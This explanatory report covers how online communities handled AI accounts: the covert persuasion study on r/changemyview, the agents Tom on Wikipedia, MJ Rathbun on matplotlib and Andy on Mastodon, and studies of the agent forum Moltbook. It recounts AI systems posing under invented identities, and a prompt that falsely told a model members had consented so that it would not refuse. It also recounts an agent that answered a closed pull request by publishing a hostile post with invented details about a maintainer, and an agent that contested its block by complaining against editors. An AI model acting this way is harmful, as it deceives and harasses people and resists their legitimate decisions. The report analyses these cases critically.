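Personalisation added little. The difference between 16.8% and 18.0% is far too small to detect with samples of this size. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large later studies that attribute AI persuasion to the large volume of factual claims, some of them fabricated, rather than to personalisation.

### Why training on deltas did not do best

Of the three models, the community-aligned one is most like a newcomer who studies what a community rewards. The researchers intended it to match r/changemyview's style and "implicit norms". It earned deltas about half as often as the other two.

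Chance could account for some of the gap between 9.0% and 16.8%. If the team split the 478 posts evenly, a gap that large would appear about one time in 25 even if the two methods were equally good.

The choice of models is another possible reason, unrelated to norms. Three models wrote the generic and personalised drafts, whereas a single model wrote all the community-aligned ones. A tournament works better when the drafts differ, and 16 drafts from one fine-tuned model may have been much alike. The draft paper includes no test of ordinary GPT-4o alone, so the effect of the training can't be separated from that of dropping the other two models.

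The training data may also have contributed to the problem. It included comments that had earned deltas but not the many that had failed to. Training a model only on successes gives it no way to separate the features that persuaded readers from those that are simply common on the forum. This may lead to over-imitation, in which the model copies members' incidental habits along with the behaviour that matters. Deltas also depend on who awards them, since an argument about school funding may persuade one poster but not another.

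Some evidence suggests that matching the local style was not essential. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which moderators had released with Reddit's permission, using another language model to label the rhetoric in each. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Earlier studies had found that most human replies on the forum contained no claim to authority.

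Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement or correction in 93% of the comments and consider this another departure from human habits. Some of this disagreement must come from the forum's rule that direct replies challenge the post. The researchers did not compare the comments with human replies in the same threads, and the release does not identify the condition behind each comment. Even so, the accounts seem to have done well without sounding much like the members around them.

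Members award deltas for persuasion, not for acceptable conduct. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) called the subreddit "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value". A model could hardly have learned that norm from deltas, because the members who awarded them assumed that people had written the comments. The researchers already knew the rule and decided to break it.

### Invented lives

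Many of the comments included a false biography. In one, the account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. In others, accounts claimed to be a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments contained a first-person claim to a demographic, professional or experience-based identity.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thinks these inventions undermine the comparison with people. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a prompt from the study that forbade lying about facts and real events but told the model "you are allowed to make up a persona". Debaters who can invent a relevant life story may do better than those limited to their own. In that case, the experiment measured the value of lying as well as the skill of the models, and people with the same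 freedom might have closed part of the gap.

It seems unlikely that as many as 43% of human replies contain an invented identity, though members of an anonymous forum can lie too, and some replies in the human baseline may come from people who did.

False identities appeared in 43% of the comments. That is more than a third, so if the three conditions were about equal in size, some must have appeared outside the personalised condition, although The Decoder suggests that they belonged to it. The generic replies may therefore have had the same advantage, which would help to explain why they did nearly as well as the personalised ones.

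A first check would compare how often comments with and without an invented identity earned deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed counted the identities but did not make that comparison. The comparison would not be conclusive, since the models may have used personal stories mainly on topics where people were already easier to persuade. A better experiment would bar the models from using a persona in some replies, chosen at random.

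### Who caught the accounts

*Can AI Change Your View?* states that members "never raised concerns" that AI might have generated the comments, and presents this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Some later descriptions go further. Jaidka and Ahmed, for example, write of 34 accounts posting over four months, as if all of them had lasted.

The shadowbans contradict that version, because Reddit's filters had hidden 62% of the accounts before most of the experiment took place. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson similarly said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company had not known about the experiment. This is consistent with the spokesperson's statement, because software can hide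 an account as likely spam without anybody learning who runs it.

The reported deltas also fit a small group of surviving accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed give a range of 6 to 12 deltas per account, and their archive contains 33 accounts. If all 33 had earned at least 6, the total would be at least 198, but the accounts earned 137. Thirteen accounts in that range would have earned between 78 and 156 in total, which is consistent with 137.

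The claim that nobody noticed therefore applies to the 13 accounts that Reddit failed to hide. Members had little or no chance to judge the 21 that it hid. Reddit has not explained why it caught some accounts and missed others, and the reason may have had little to do with what they wrote. Filtering accounts by their behaviour is a different defence from having readers judge their arguments, and readers apparently caught none of the accounts that the filter missed.

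The experiment also tested members' judgement under conditions that favoured the accounts. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never had to keep up a conversation. A reader typically saw one comment of a little over 200 words, which had been chosen from 16 candidates and checked by a researcher.

Some members may have had doubts and kept quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3, which suggests that members can't normally accuse one another of being AI in public. If so, their silence is weak evidence that everyone was fooled, although nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone had complained to the moderators privately.

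The models also learned nothing from the shadowbans. The researchers arguably adapted, since they found out which accounts Reddit had hidden and continued with the others.

### The case for the experiment, and the complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to inform the members. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the hostile response surprised the researchers. The two sides argued for more than a month before the moderators told the community on 26 April.

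The researchers said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Earlier studies had mostly used paid participants who knew someone was observing them, and people who expect a persuasion attempt may react differently. The researchers also argued that malicious operators could already do the same on a larger scale, and that a small study with human review carried little risk.

The need for realism is a serious argument against telling members in advance, but a much weaker one against telling the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators say they would have refused, so asking them would probably have prevented the experiment on that forum. But they had worked with other researchers before, and one moderator told Retraction Watch that the subreddit is happy to help people who ask first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics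 concerns*).

The moderators also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview without involving members who had not consented. An offline test can compare a model's arguments with people's, but it can't show whether a live community would accept the model as a member, which is the part of the Zurich study that had no obvious substitute.

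Human review missed some objectionable content. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The instructions to the model that inferred members' personal details also falsely stated that members "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably to stop the model from refusing.

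In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained how an ethics committee might judge such a study. Researchers can sometimes do without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge gained would justify it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research within a community also requires permission from whoever is responsible for it, such as a school's administration. Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably ruled out calling the study low-risk. She admitted that a committee might not have foreseen the impersonation.

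The researchers said their university had approved the study, but the university's account was less definite. Its ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow the last part. The moderators said the researchers had also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again.

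The moderators asked the university for an apology, an internal review and help preventing publication. The ethics committee replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but had no power to block a paper. It considered the risks minimal and the findings important, so it thought suppressing them would be disproportionate. The moderators disagreed, arguing that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage others to repeat it.

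Responsibility became harder to assign after that. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students took part while it was running. If so, the university had little authority left over the person the committee had warned. Zurich's data protection commissioner said her office did not know whether it would have to investigate the university or individuals.

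Reddit banned the remaining accounts, removed their comments and announced formal legal demands. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection as a result, and it later introduced broader measures against undisclosed automation. The university's committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

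Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised to the members and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. Because they withdrew the paper, other researchers can't check its success rates against the full data, and the released comments don't show which condition produced them.

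## Agents that took part openly, 2025–2026

The accounts on r/changemyview depended on nobody knowing they were software. By early 2026, other operators were running agents that disclosed this on a profile page or when asked. Communities then had to decide how to treat these agents, and few had written their rules with them in mind.

Some of these agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that spread in early 2026 and lets a language model work from its operator's computer for days at a time. A plain-text file called SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality. Both the operator and the agent can edit this file, so it is hard to tell afterwards where a behaviour came from.

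### Wikipedia's rules for bots and AI text

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002 and relies on them for repetitive work such as correcting common misspellings. An operator needs approval before starting one and must file a public request describing the task. Other editors comment, and a group of experienced volunteers usually asks for a short trial before deciding. An approved bot's user page typically has the operator's name, a list of the bot's tasks and an instruction for administrators to block it if it malfunctions.

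Approval therefore ties a bot to a known task and a responsible person. An agent that chooses its own topics fits this process badly because its operator can't list in advance what it will edit.

English Wikipedia has separate rules for text written by language models, and it tightened them quickly. In August 2025, it began letting editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. On 24 November 2025, the community adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (Willison 2025). The guideline did not forbid using them to edit existing articles.

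On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader rule. The current version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to "generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The guideline also makes an exception for translation. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors for months.

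### Tom on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, while the narrower guideline was still in force, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing. It wrote articles on Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, two approaches to AI safety, and on Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers. Volunteers accepted some of its changes at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

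The fullest account of what followed is *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. It describes the Long Bets article as a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. But volunteer patrollers look at every new article, and on 6 March they flagged this one as AI-written.

The agent soon replied that it was built with Anthropic's Claude model and ran on OpenClaw. It admitted that it had not applied for bot approval. It posted a notice on its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources.

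One editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models stop responding, and the account stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account indefinitely.

Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, where editors leave one another messages. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked on Tom's talk page what the agent's purpose had been, in case it was still running. Tom answered at length the next day and gave what it said was its operator's full name. Somebody posted the string again, but this time it had no effect.

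Tom then filed what amounted to a formal complaint against an editor, citing three of Wikipedia's conduct policies. It said the editor had been uncivil in calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots. It described the string as harassment, and requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had published a name itself. The block prevented Tom from taking the complaint to the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

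Tom's complaint showed a good command of the written rules, citing relevant policies by their Wikipedia shortcuts, and Tom knew where such a complaint should go. Tom showed much less awareness of its own position as a newcomer who had just been blocked for breaking the rules. A newcomer in that position rarely wins support by accusing the people who are discussing the block, and most human editors would know this without reading it anywhere.

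In a post on its own blog called "The Interrogation", Tom later conceded that the block was fair, but it portrayed the editors as hostile and left out the complaint. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it objected to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices". It also wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

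### Which rule Tom broke, and what editors expected

Tom broke two of Wikipedia's written rules. According to ForkLog, the editor who blocked it cited the ban on unregistered bots. Tom's new articles also broke the guideline on writing articles with large language models, as it stood in early March.

Editors adopted the stricter ban about two weeks after they flagged the account, so the ban can't have been the reason for the block. Some coverage conflates the two, including Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. Gizmodo gives the correct order and reports that editors discussed at length how to handle the account, which suggests that the existing rules did not settle the matter for them.

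The editors were probably bothered partly because they expected contributors to put in effort. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" in which editors put significant work into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Tom said it checked its citations automatically against scholarly databases. That might catch an invented reference, but a volunteer would still have to read the source to see whether it supported the sentence. As on Stack Overflow, checking a contribution had become much more work than writing one.

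Editors also expect somebody to answer for an edit. Tom's promise to take responsibility did not give them much assurance, since a block has little effect on an agent and its operator can start another. The name it supplied also caused trouble, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's identity and editors could not tell whether the name was correct or whether any person had decided to publish it.

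Volunteers had been debating such cases since mid-February, in a discussion with more than 140 comments from over 36 participants. Some thought an existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule dealt with accounts that edit very fast or in great volume, whereas an agent can work at a human pace, as Tom had.

A few editors wondered whether Tom was a person playing a part. One answered that it made no difference to how they should proceed. That seems right for the decision to block Tom, who was posting articles written by a model either way. Whether a person was behind Tom matters more for judging what an agent does on its own.

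### How much Tom's operator did

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, confirmed that he ran Tom. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting.

The two later acts that looked most like defiance, the return to the talk page and the angry blog posts, may both have had some human help. According to The Wikipedian, the editor named in the complaint searched the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two uses of the string. Particle.news reports that Jacobs said he might have suggested that Tom write about the episode.

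### A refused contribution to matplotlib

The other well-documented case took place a month earlier on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. It involved Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which volunteer maintainers review and either merge into the code or close.

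In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. The agent reported that this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. It was fairly open about being an agent. It disclosed this on its website, and Willison (2026) noticed that its profile carried the crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw.

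Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. He had found the possible improvement himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks, which took him longer than making the change would have. Maintainers mark such tasks as "good first issues" so that new programmers can learn on something small and useful, and they lose that chance when an agent completes the task.

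The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and found a merged change that had brought a 25% speed-up. It published a post of about 1,100 words in which it accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice and said he had acted out of insecurity because an AI could do his work. It then linked to the post in the pull request thread. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the case, Shambaugh says the agent also searched for his personal information and presented invented details as fact.

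In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent described the previous two hours and concluded that some contributors block AI submissions regardless of merit, that "research is weaponizable", and that it should "fight back" (Rathbun, 2026). Its plans included appealing to other maintainers and documenting future refusals to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

This is a clear example of an agent inferring the wrong norm from a sanction. The refusal came with a reason, which the agent quoted but treated as evidence of bias. The agent was right that nobody had reviewed the code before closing the request, but it wrongly assumed that code quality was the only thing a maintainer could reasonably care about.

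The quality argument also failed on the merits, because the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it to merge from anyone. A human newcomer might well have been annoyed by this, but would at least have gained some practice and feedback, which was the reason for posting the task.

### The maintainers' answer

Shambaugh answered the agent in the thread, politely and in some detail. He wrote that people and agents were still developing norms for dealing with each other, and that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He said that if the agent disagreed with a decision, it should first have asked for an explanation. He added that the attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see how this new situation developed.

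Shambaugh also told the agent that it could have learned why matplotlib was not accepting AI contributions there from any of three places: the contribution guidelines, the comments on the issue or the project's introductory page. He later said he had written the reply mainly for future agents that might read the page.

It is less clear how explicit the guidelines were in February. The *Contributing guide* from a 2025 Matplotlib release calls for "authentic engagement" and requires people who use AI to understand their changes and be able to explain them. It does not mention agents, and it describes good first issues only as suited to new contributors. Shambaugh says the policy at the time of the incident required a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes.

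Matplotlib's current guide lists agents that interact directly with the project, including those that only comment, among the unacceptable uses of AI. It also explains that good first issues exist to bring in people who may stay, so maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for them. Previously, this was partly an unwritten understanding among maintainers.

The attack persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full thread. This is his impression rather than a count, but it fits the agent's post, which did not explain why the maintainers had reserved the task.

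The agent apologised in the thread and in another post. It did not attack anyone else and kept submitting code to other projects.

### Whether anyone told it to attack

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after about a week and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to schedule its own work. Day to day, the operator guided it with messages a few words long, and usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests.

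By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional".

The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently, reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub, and this instruction may matter more than any of these messages. A post about the refusal was therefore more or less what the agent had been set up to write, but its attack on a named person was unexpected.

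Its SOUL.md file helps explain the tone. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained nothing about harassing people and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it, though spelling mistakes in several other lines suggest a human wrote those.

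Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence is the account's GitHub activity. He found that the account had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch.

The record makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything. It is weaker evidence against a single instruction, which the operator could have sent at any time during those 59 hours. The operator's account doesn't settle this either, because it is anonymous, nobody can check the SOUL.md file against an independent copy, and the operator had a motive to play down their own part. Still, the apology and the absence of further attacks fit poor supervision better than a deliberate campaign.

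### One agent on several Mastodon servers

Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers that exchange posts but set their own rules. An agent called Andy, built on Claude, registered on several of these servers and marked its account as a bot. Most of the story comes from Andy itself, which reports in *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* that mastodon.social suspended it, explaining that the server "does not host generative AI accounts".

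The posts moderators cited included one in which Andy told another user that it kept memory files and had an operator. Andy concluded that it had lost the account for being honest. The rule as quoted excludes AI accounts, honest or not, so the moderators probably used the admission as proof that the rule applied.

Andy also wrote that most of its accounts on seven other servers were welcome, but in its own list only one, on toot.wales, was confirmed to be working. Three were stuck at a test meant to keep out automated sign-ups, and three more had login problems. On toot.wales it had posted with "no questions asked", which might mean that the moderators tolerate labelled agents or had not noticed this one.

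Andy took the sanction more calmly than Tom and MJ Rathbun did. It called the policy coherent, said the server had the right to exclude AI accounts, and advised other agents to read each server's rules before joining. Andy had learned which community would accept it, but under mastodon.social's rule, nothing it did there would have been acceptable.

### Content, disclosure and change after a sanction

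| Agent and community | How it disclosed | Sanction | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, Wikipedia | User-page notice, after patrollers flagged an article | Indefinite block, then loss of talk-page access | Filed a complaint; blogged about the episode |
| MJ Rathbun, matplotlib | Its own website | Closed pull request, no immediate ban | Attacked the maintainer, apologised, kept submitting code elsewhere |
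| Andy, mastodon.social | Bot label | Suspension | Continued on another server |

Good content did little to help any of the three agents. Some of Tom's edits survived at first, but the decisions that ended each agent's participation were based mainly on what kind of account it was. These cases don't show how a community would treat an agent that had permission to take part and wrote well.

Disclosure won the agents some patience. An editor asked Tom about its purpose after the block, and Shambaugh chose not to ban MJ Rathbun. Both responses may have been due as much to the agents' novelty as to their honesty, and communities may become less curious as such accounts become common. Disclosure also made the agents easier to refuse, because Shambaugh could rely on MJ Rathbun's website, and mastodon.social on Andy's description of itself, as evidence that they were agents.

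Agents that hid what they were did not reliably fare better. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-written edits to various articles and ignored warnings. Editors blocked it too, and unlike Tom, it did not protest.

MJ Rathbun comes closest to having changed its behaviour after a sanction, since it apologised and did not repeat the attack. But a maintainer had explained the norm to it at length, its comment on the pull request had drawn negative feedback, and at some point its operator told it to be more professional. The agent later commented that its operator had also told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. Nobody can tell which of these caused the change. The agent kept sending projects code that their maintainers had not asked for.

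These reported incidents are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often agents clash with communities, and they probably make agents look more quarrelsome than they usually are. Tom and MJ Rathbun became news because they argued in public, and Andy's case is known because the agent wrote about it. A reporter would be unlikely to cover an agent that accepted a refusal and stopped, or one whose small corrections nobody minded.

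### Awards from a labelled bot

An experiment on Reddit tested how members receive visible automation under more controlled conditions. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) created two accounts, one that looked like an ordinary person's and one that was plainly a bot. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they used these accounts to give awards to fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest subreddits.

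An award is a badge that appears under a post or comment, and each one cost about a dollar. It came with a short message that began either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message then praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The two accounts and four reasons made eight versions, and a control group received nothing. The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments to the nine groups, with 263 to 275 in each.

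They expected a bot to have more influence when it praised logic or announced a lottery result, because people trust machines to calculate and to follow procedures. They expected the apparent human to do better with empathy and morals.

The results mostly contradicted them. No version made recipients post more over the next 12 hours. Recipients of the bot's lottery award posted less and wrote fewer words in total than the control group. The clearest difference was that people were more likely to reply privately, usually to say thank you, when the award seemed to come from a person.

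The apparent harm from the lottery award may be due to chance. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for their length, but the researchers made many comparisons and reported these figures without the correction they had originally planned. Correcting for only the eight comparisons with the control group on length would raise 0.009 to about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

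The gap in replies is better evidence of how people treat a labelled account. Recipients evidently noticed the label, and many who would have thanked a stranger did not thank a bot. Oda and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reacted less warmly, but also less angrily, to machines than to other people. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that Reddit users take removal notices less personally when they come from bots.

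Neither account in the experiment was an AI agent, and neither required anything from the community. The recipient of a dollar award with a fixed message has nothing to check or dispute, whereas Tom's articles and MJ Rathbun's code created work for volunteers. Members who ignore a bot's compliment may be much less indifferent to a bot whose articles or code they have to review.

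## Moltbook, a forum whose members are agents

On Wikipedia, GitHub and Mastodon, people decided how to treat the agents that turned up. Moltbook, where Tom wrote about being blocked, is meant for agents, and people are only supposed to watch. That makes it an obvious place to look at whether agents can maintain norms and reputations among themselves.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he explained the idea to his own OpenClaw agent, and they soon had a working prototype. Five days after he began, the site claimed 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) notes that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, because anyone could register agents in bulk.

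*Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported in March that Meta was buying the site and that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta then replaced Moltbook's five simple rules with formal terms of service that make users liable for what their agents do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The site is still running. In early June it listed 2.9 million registered agents, of which people had verified about 207,000.

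### Posts, votes and a timed loop

Moltbook looks much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, reply in threads, upvote and downvote posts and comments, and earn karma.

Unlike people, agents visit Moltbook on a schedule, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). An owner installs skill.md, a file that instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a scheduler that wakes it at intervals. At each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It might read the feed, comment on something and write a post before stopping. The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

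Whoever edits the checklist can therefore change, within hours, what thousands of members do. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six such edits and compared activity before and after each. Their data covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March.

### Recurring posts and complaints about spam

The main evidence for norms comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed about 148,000 agents through the site's first month. It used software to group similar posts within each of the 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear convention. It judged that they did in 406 of the 861 groups, and 130 of the 189 submolts had at least one such group.

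Recurring patterns are weak evidence of norms, though, because a script that posts the same template all day creates a pattern even if nobody reacts when it is broken. Moltbook had a lot of scripted content. In Feng and colleagues' data, 57.2% of all posts contained commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, and on 9 February 96% of posts did. Some of the groups that the model labelled as norms consisted of these commands. Feng and colleagues checked the model's labels against the commands and found an almost perfect match, but recognising a template is much easier than recognising a norm.

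Complaints about the token posts are better evidence. Feng and colleagues searched 160 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency for posts discussing the scheme in ordinary language. They found 886, of which 305 were complaints. Most were direct objections, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints appeared in 21 submolts that the token posts had reached and in 30 that they had not, so some agents, or their owners, were objecting to token posts elsewhere on the site.

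The complaints are a reaction to a breach, but a mild one for about 600,000 token posts. The count also doesn't show whether they had any effect on the accounts responsible.

An instruction from the site may have had more effect. On 14 February, Moltbook began using skill.md to tell agents not to promote cryptocurrency in m/general, the largest submolt. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that such posts there fell from about 24,000 a day to about 4,200. But other posting fell too, so the share promoting cryptocurrency dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and in the week after 25 February it rose to 53.1%.

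### What karma measured

Agents on Moltbook rarely downvoted, even though downvoting is the easiest sanction on a forum like this. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Upvotes on comments were also rare, with 97.3% of comments receiving none. Among posts, 46% received at least one upvote, but there were only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. On Reddit, 10–20% of votes are typically downvotes.

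Karma was very unevenly distributed. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For n agents with karma x₁ to xₙ and average karma μ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The Gini coefficient, G, is the average gap between two agents' karma, divided by twice the average karma. If every agent has the same karma, G is 0. If a fraction p of the agents share all the karma equally and the rest have none, G is 1 − p. Zerhoudi and colleagues' main figure is 0.935, although one passage gives 0.966. A forum where 6.5% of the agents shared all the karma equally and the rest had none would also have a G of 0.935.

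A reputation system can be this unequal and still be informative if a few members contribute most of what is valuable. Zerhoudi and colleagues also point out that karma was almost unrelated to how much an agent posted and commented (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). That doesn't settle whether karma is informative either, because a good reputation score should reward quality more than volume.

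A bigger problem is that some karma can't have come from the recorded votes. The agent with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had about 235,000 karma but only four posts. No post on the site had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four could have earned it at most about 31,000. Its comments might have earned some of the rest, but Zerhoudi and colleagues think such accounts received their karma from outside the voting system. Feng and colleagues mention karma scores of up to 14.6 million, more than three times the 4 million upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on all posts and comments.

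Votes may still have carried some information. Li found that posts on topics suggested in skill.md, such as how an agent had helped its owner, averaged 38 upvotes, while other posts averaged fewer than 8. Posts on suggested topics also scored higher for naturalness. Some of the difference in upvotes may be due to timing, if agents wrote more of these posts early on, when there was less competition for attention.

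Timing also complicates Feng and colleagues' finding that agents respond to rewards. They found that popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. But the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% when the heartbeat sped up in early February and the site filled with posts. If upvotes also became scarcer, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to be an early one, and most of its posts would come afterwards even if upvotes had no effect on how much it posted.

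*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed a larger set of 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Moltbook resembled human forums in several ways. For example, a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. But unlike on human forums, upvotes rose less than proportionally with the size of a discussion.

### A checklist without a voting step

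Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the lack of votes to the agents' loop, arguing that an agent votes only if its loop includes an instruction to vote. A person reading Reddit can upvote a comment on impulse, but a Moltbook agent has to send a separate command, and it spends its visit working through the checklist. The checklist prompted agents to comment but had no step for voting until about 1 March. The advice to upvote good posts was in skill.md, which agents used as a reference document.

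That claim is probably too strong, because posts collected more than 3 million upvotes in the study period, most of them before voting was on the checklist. The new checklist included the instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy", yet the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, and no group of agents kept the old checklist for comparison.

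Other changes had larger effects. On 8 February, the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. The March checklist also included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. The limit on new agents is weak evidence about norms, because software can enforce it whether or not an agent understands it. The drop in March suggests that agents follow plainly worded instructions, though other parts of the checklist changed at the same time.

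### What agents do when challenged

Members of a community also teach one another norms by objecting to what others write. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared this process in five submolts and five subreddits on similar topics, such as philosophy and building things. They searched for replies containing phrases like "source?" or "that's wrong", then checked whether the challenged author came back and clarified, corrected or defended the original comment.

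| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges after which the author returned and dealt with the point | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The last figure for Moltbook represents 4 of 1,005 challenges. Many of those 1,005 were not challenges, because the phrase search was less accurate on Moltbook. A language model confirmed 66% of the supposed challenges on Reddit but only 22% on Moltbook. Correcting for this reduces the gap in replies from about 33-fold to about 11-fold.

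The table also partly measures how conversational each forum is. On Reddit, authors returned only 6.1 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an ordinary reply at a similar point in the same thread. Moltbook agents rarely returned after any kind of reply.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment away from the site to find out whether the agents were unable to respond to the criticism or never saw it. They gave four language models the same challenges and varied whether the model could read the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether it had more than one turn. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could read the challenge, 40.9% of its replies contained a phrase such as "to clarify" or "fair point". The share was 7.8% when it saw no text and 7.3% when it saw a related comment that did not disagree, so the model was responding to the disagreement.

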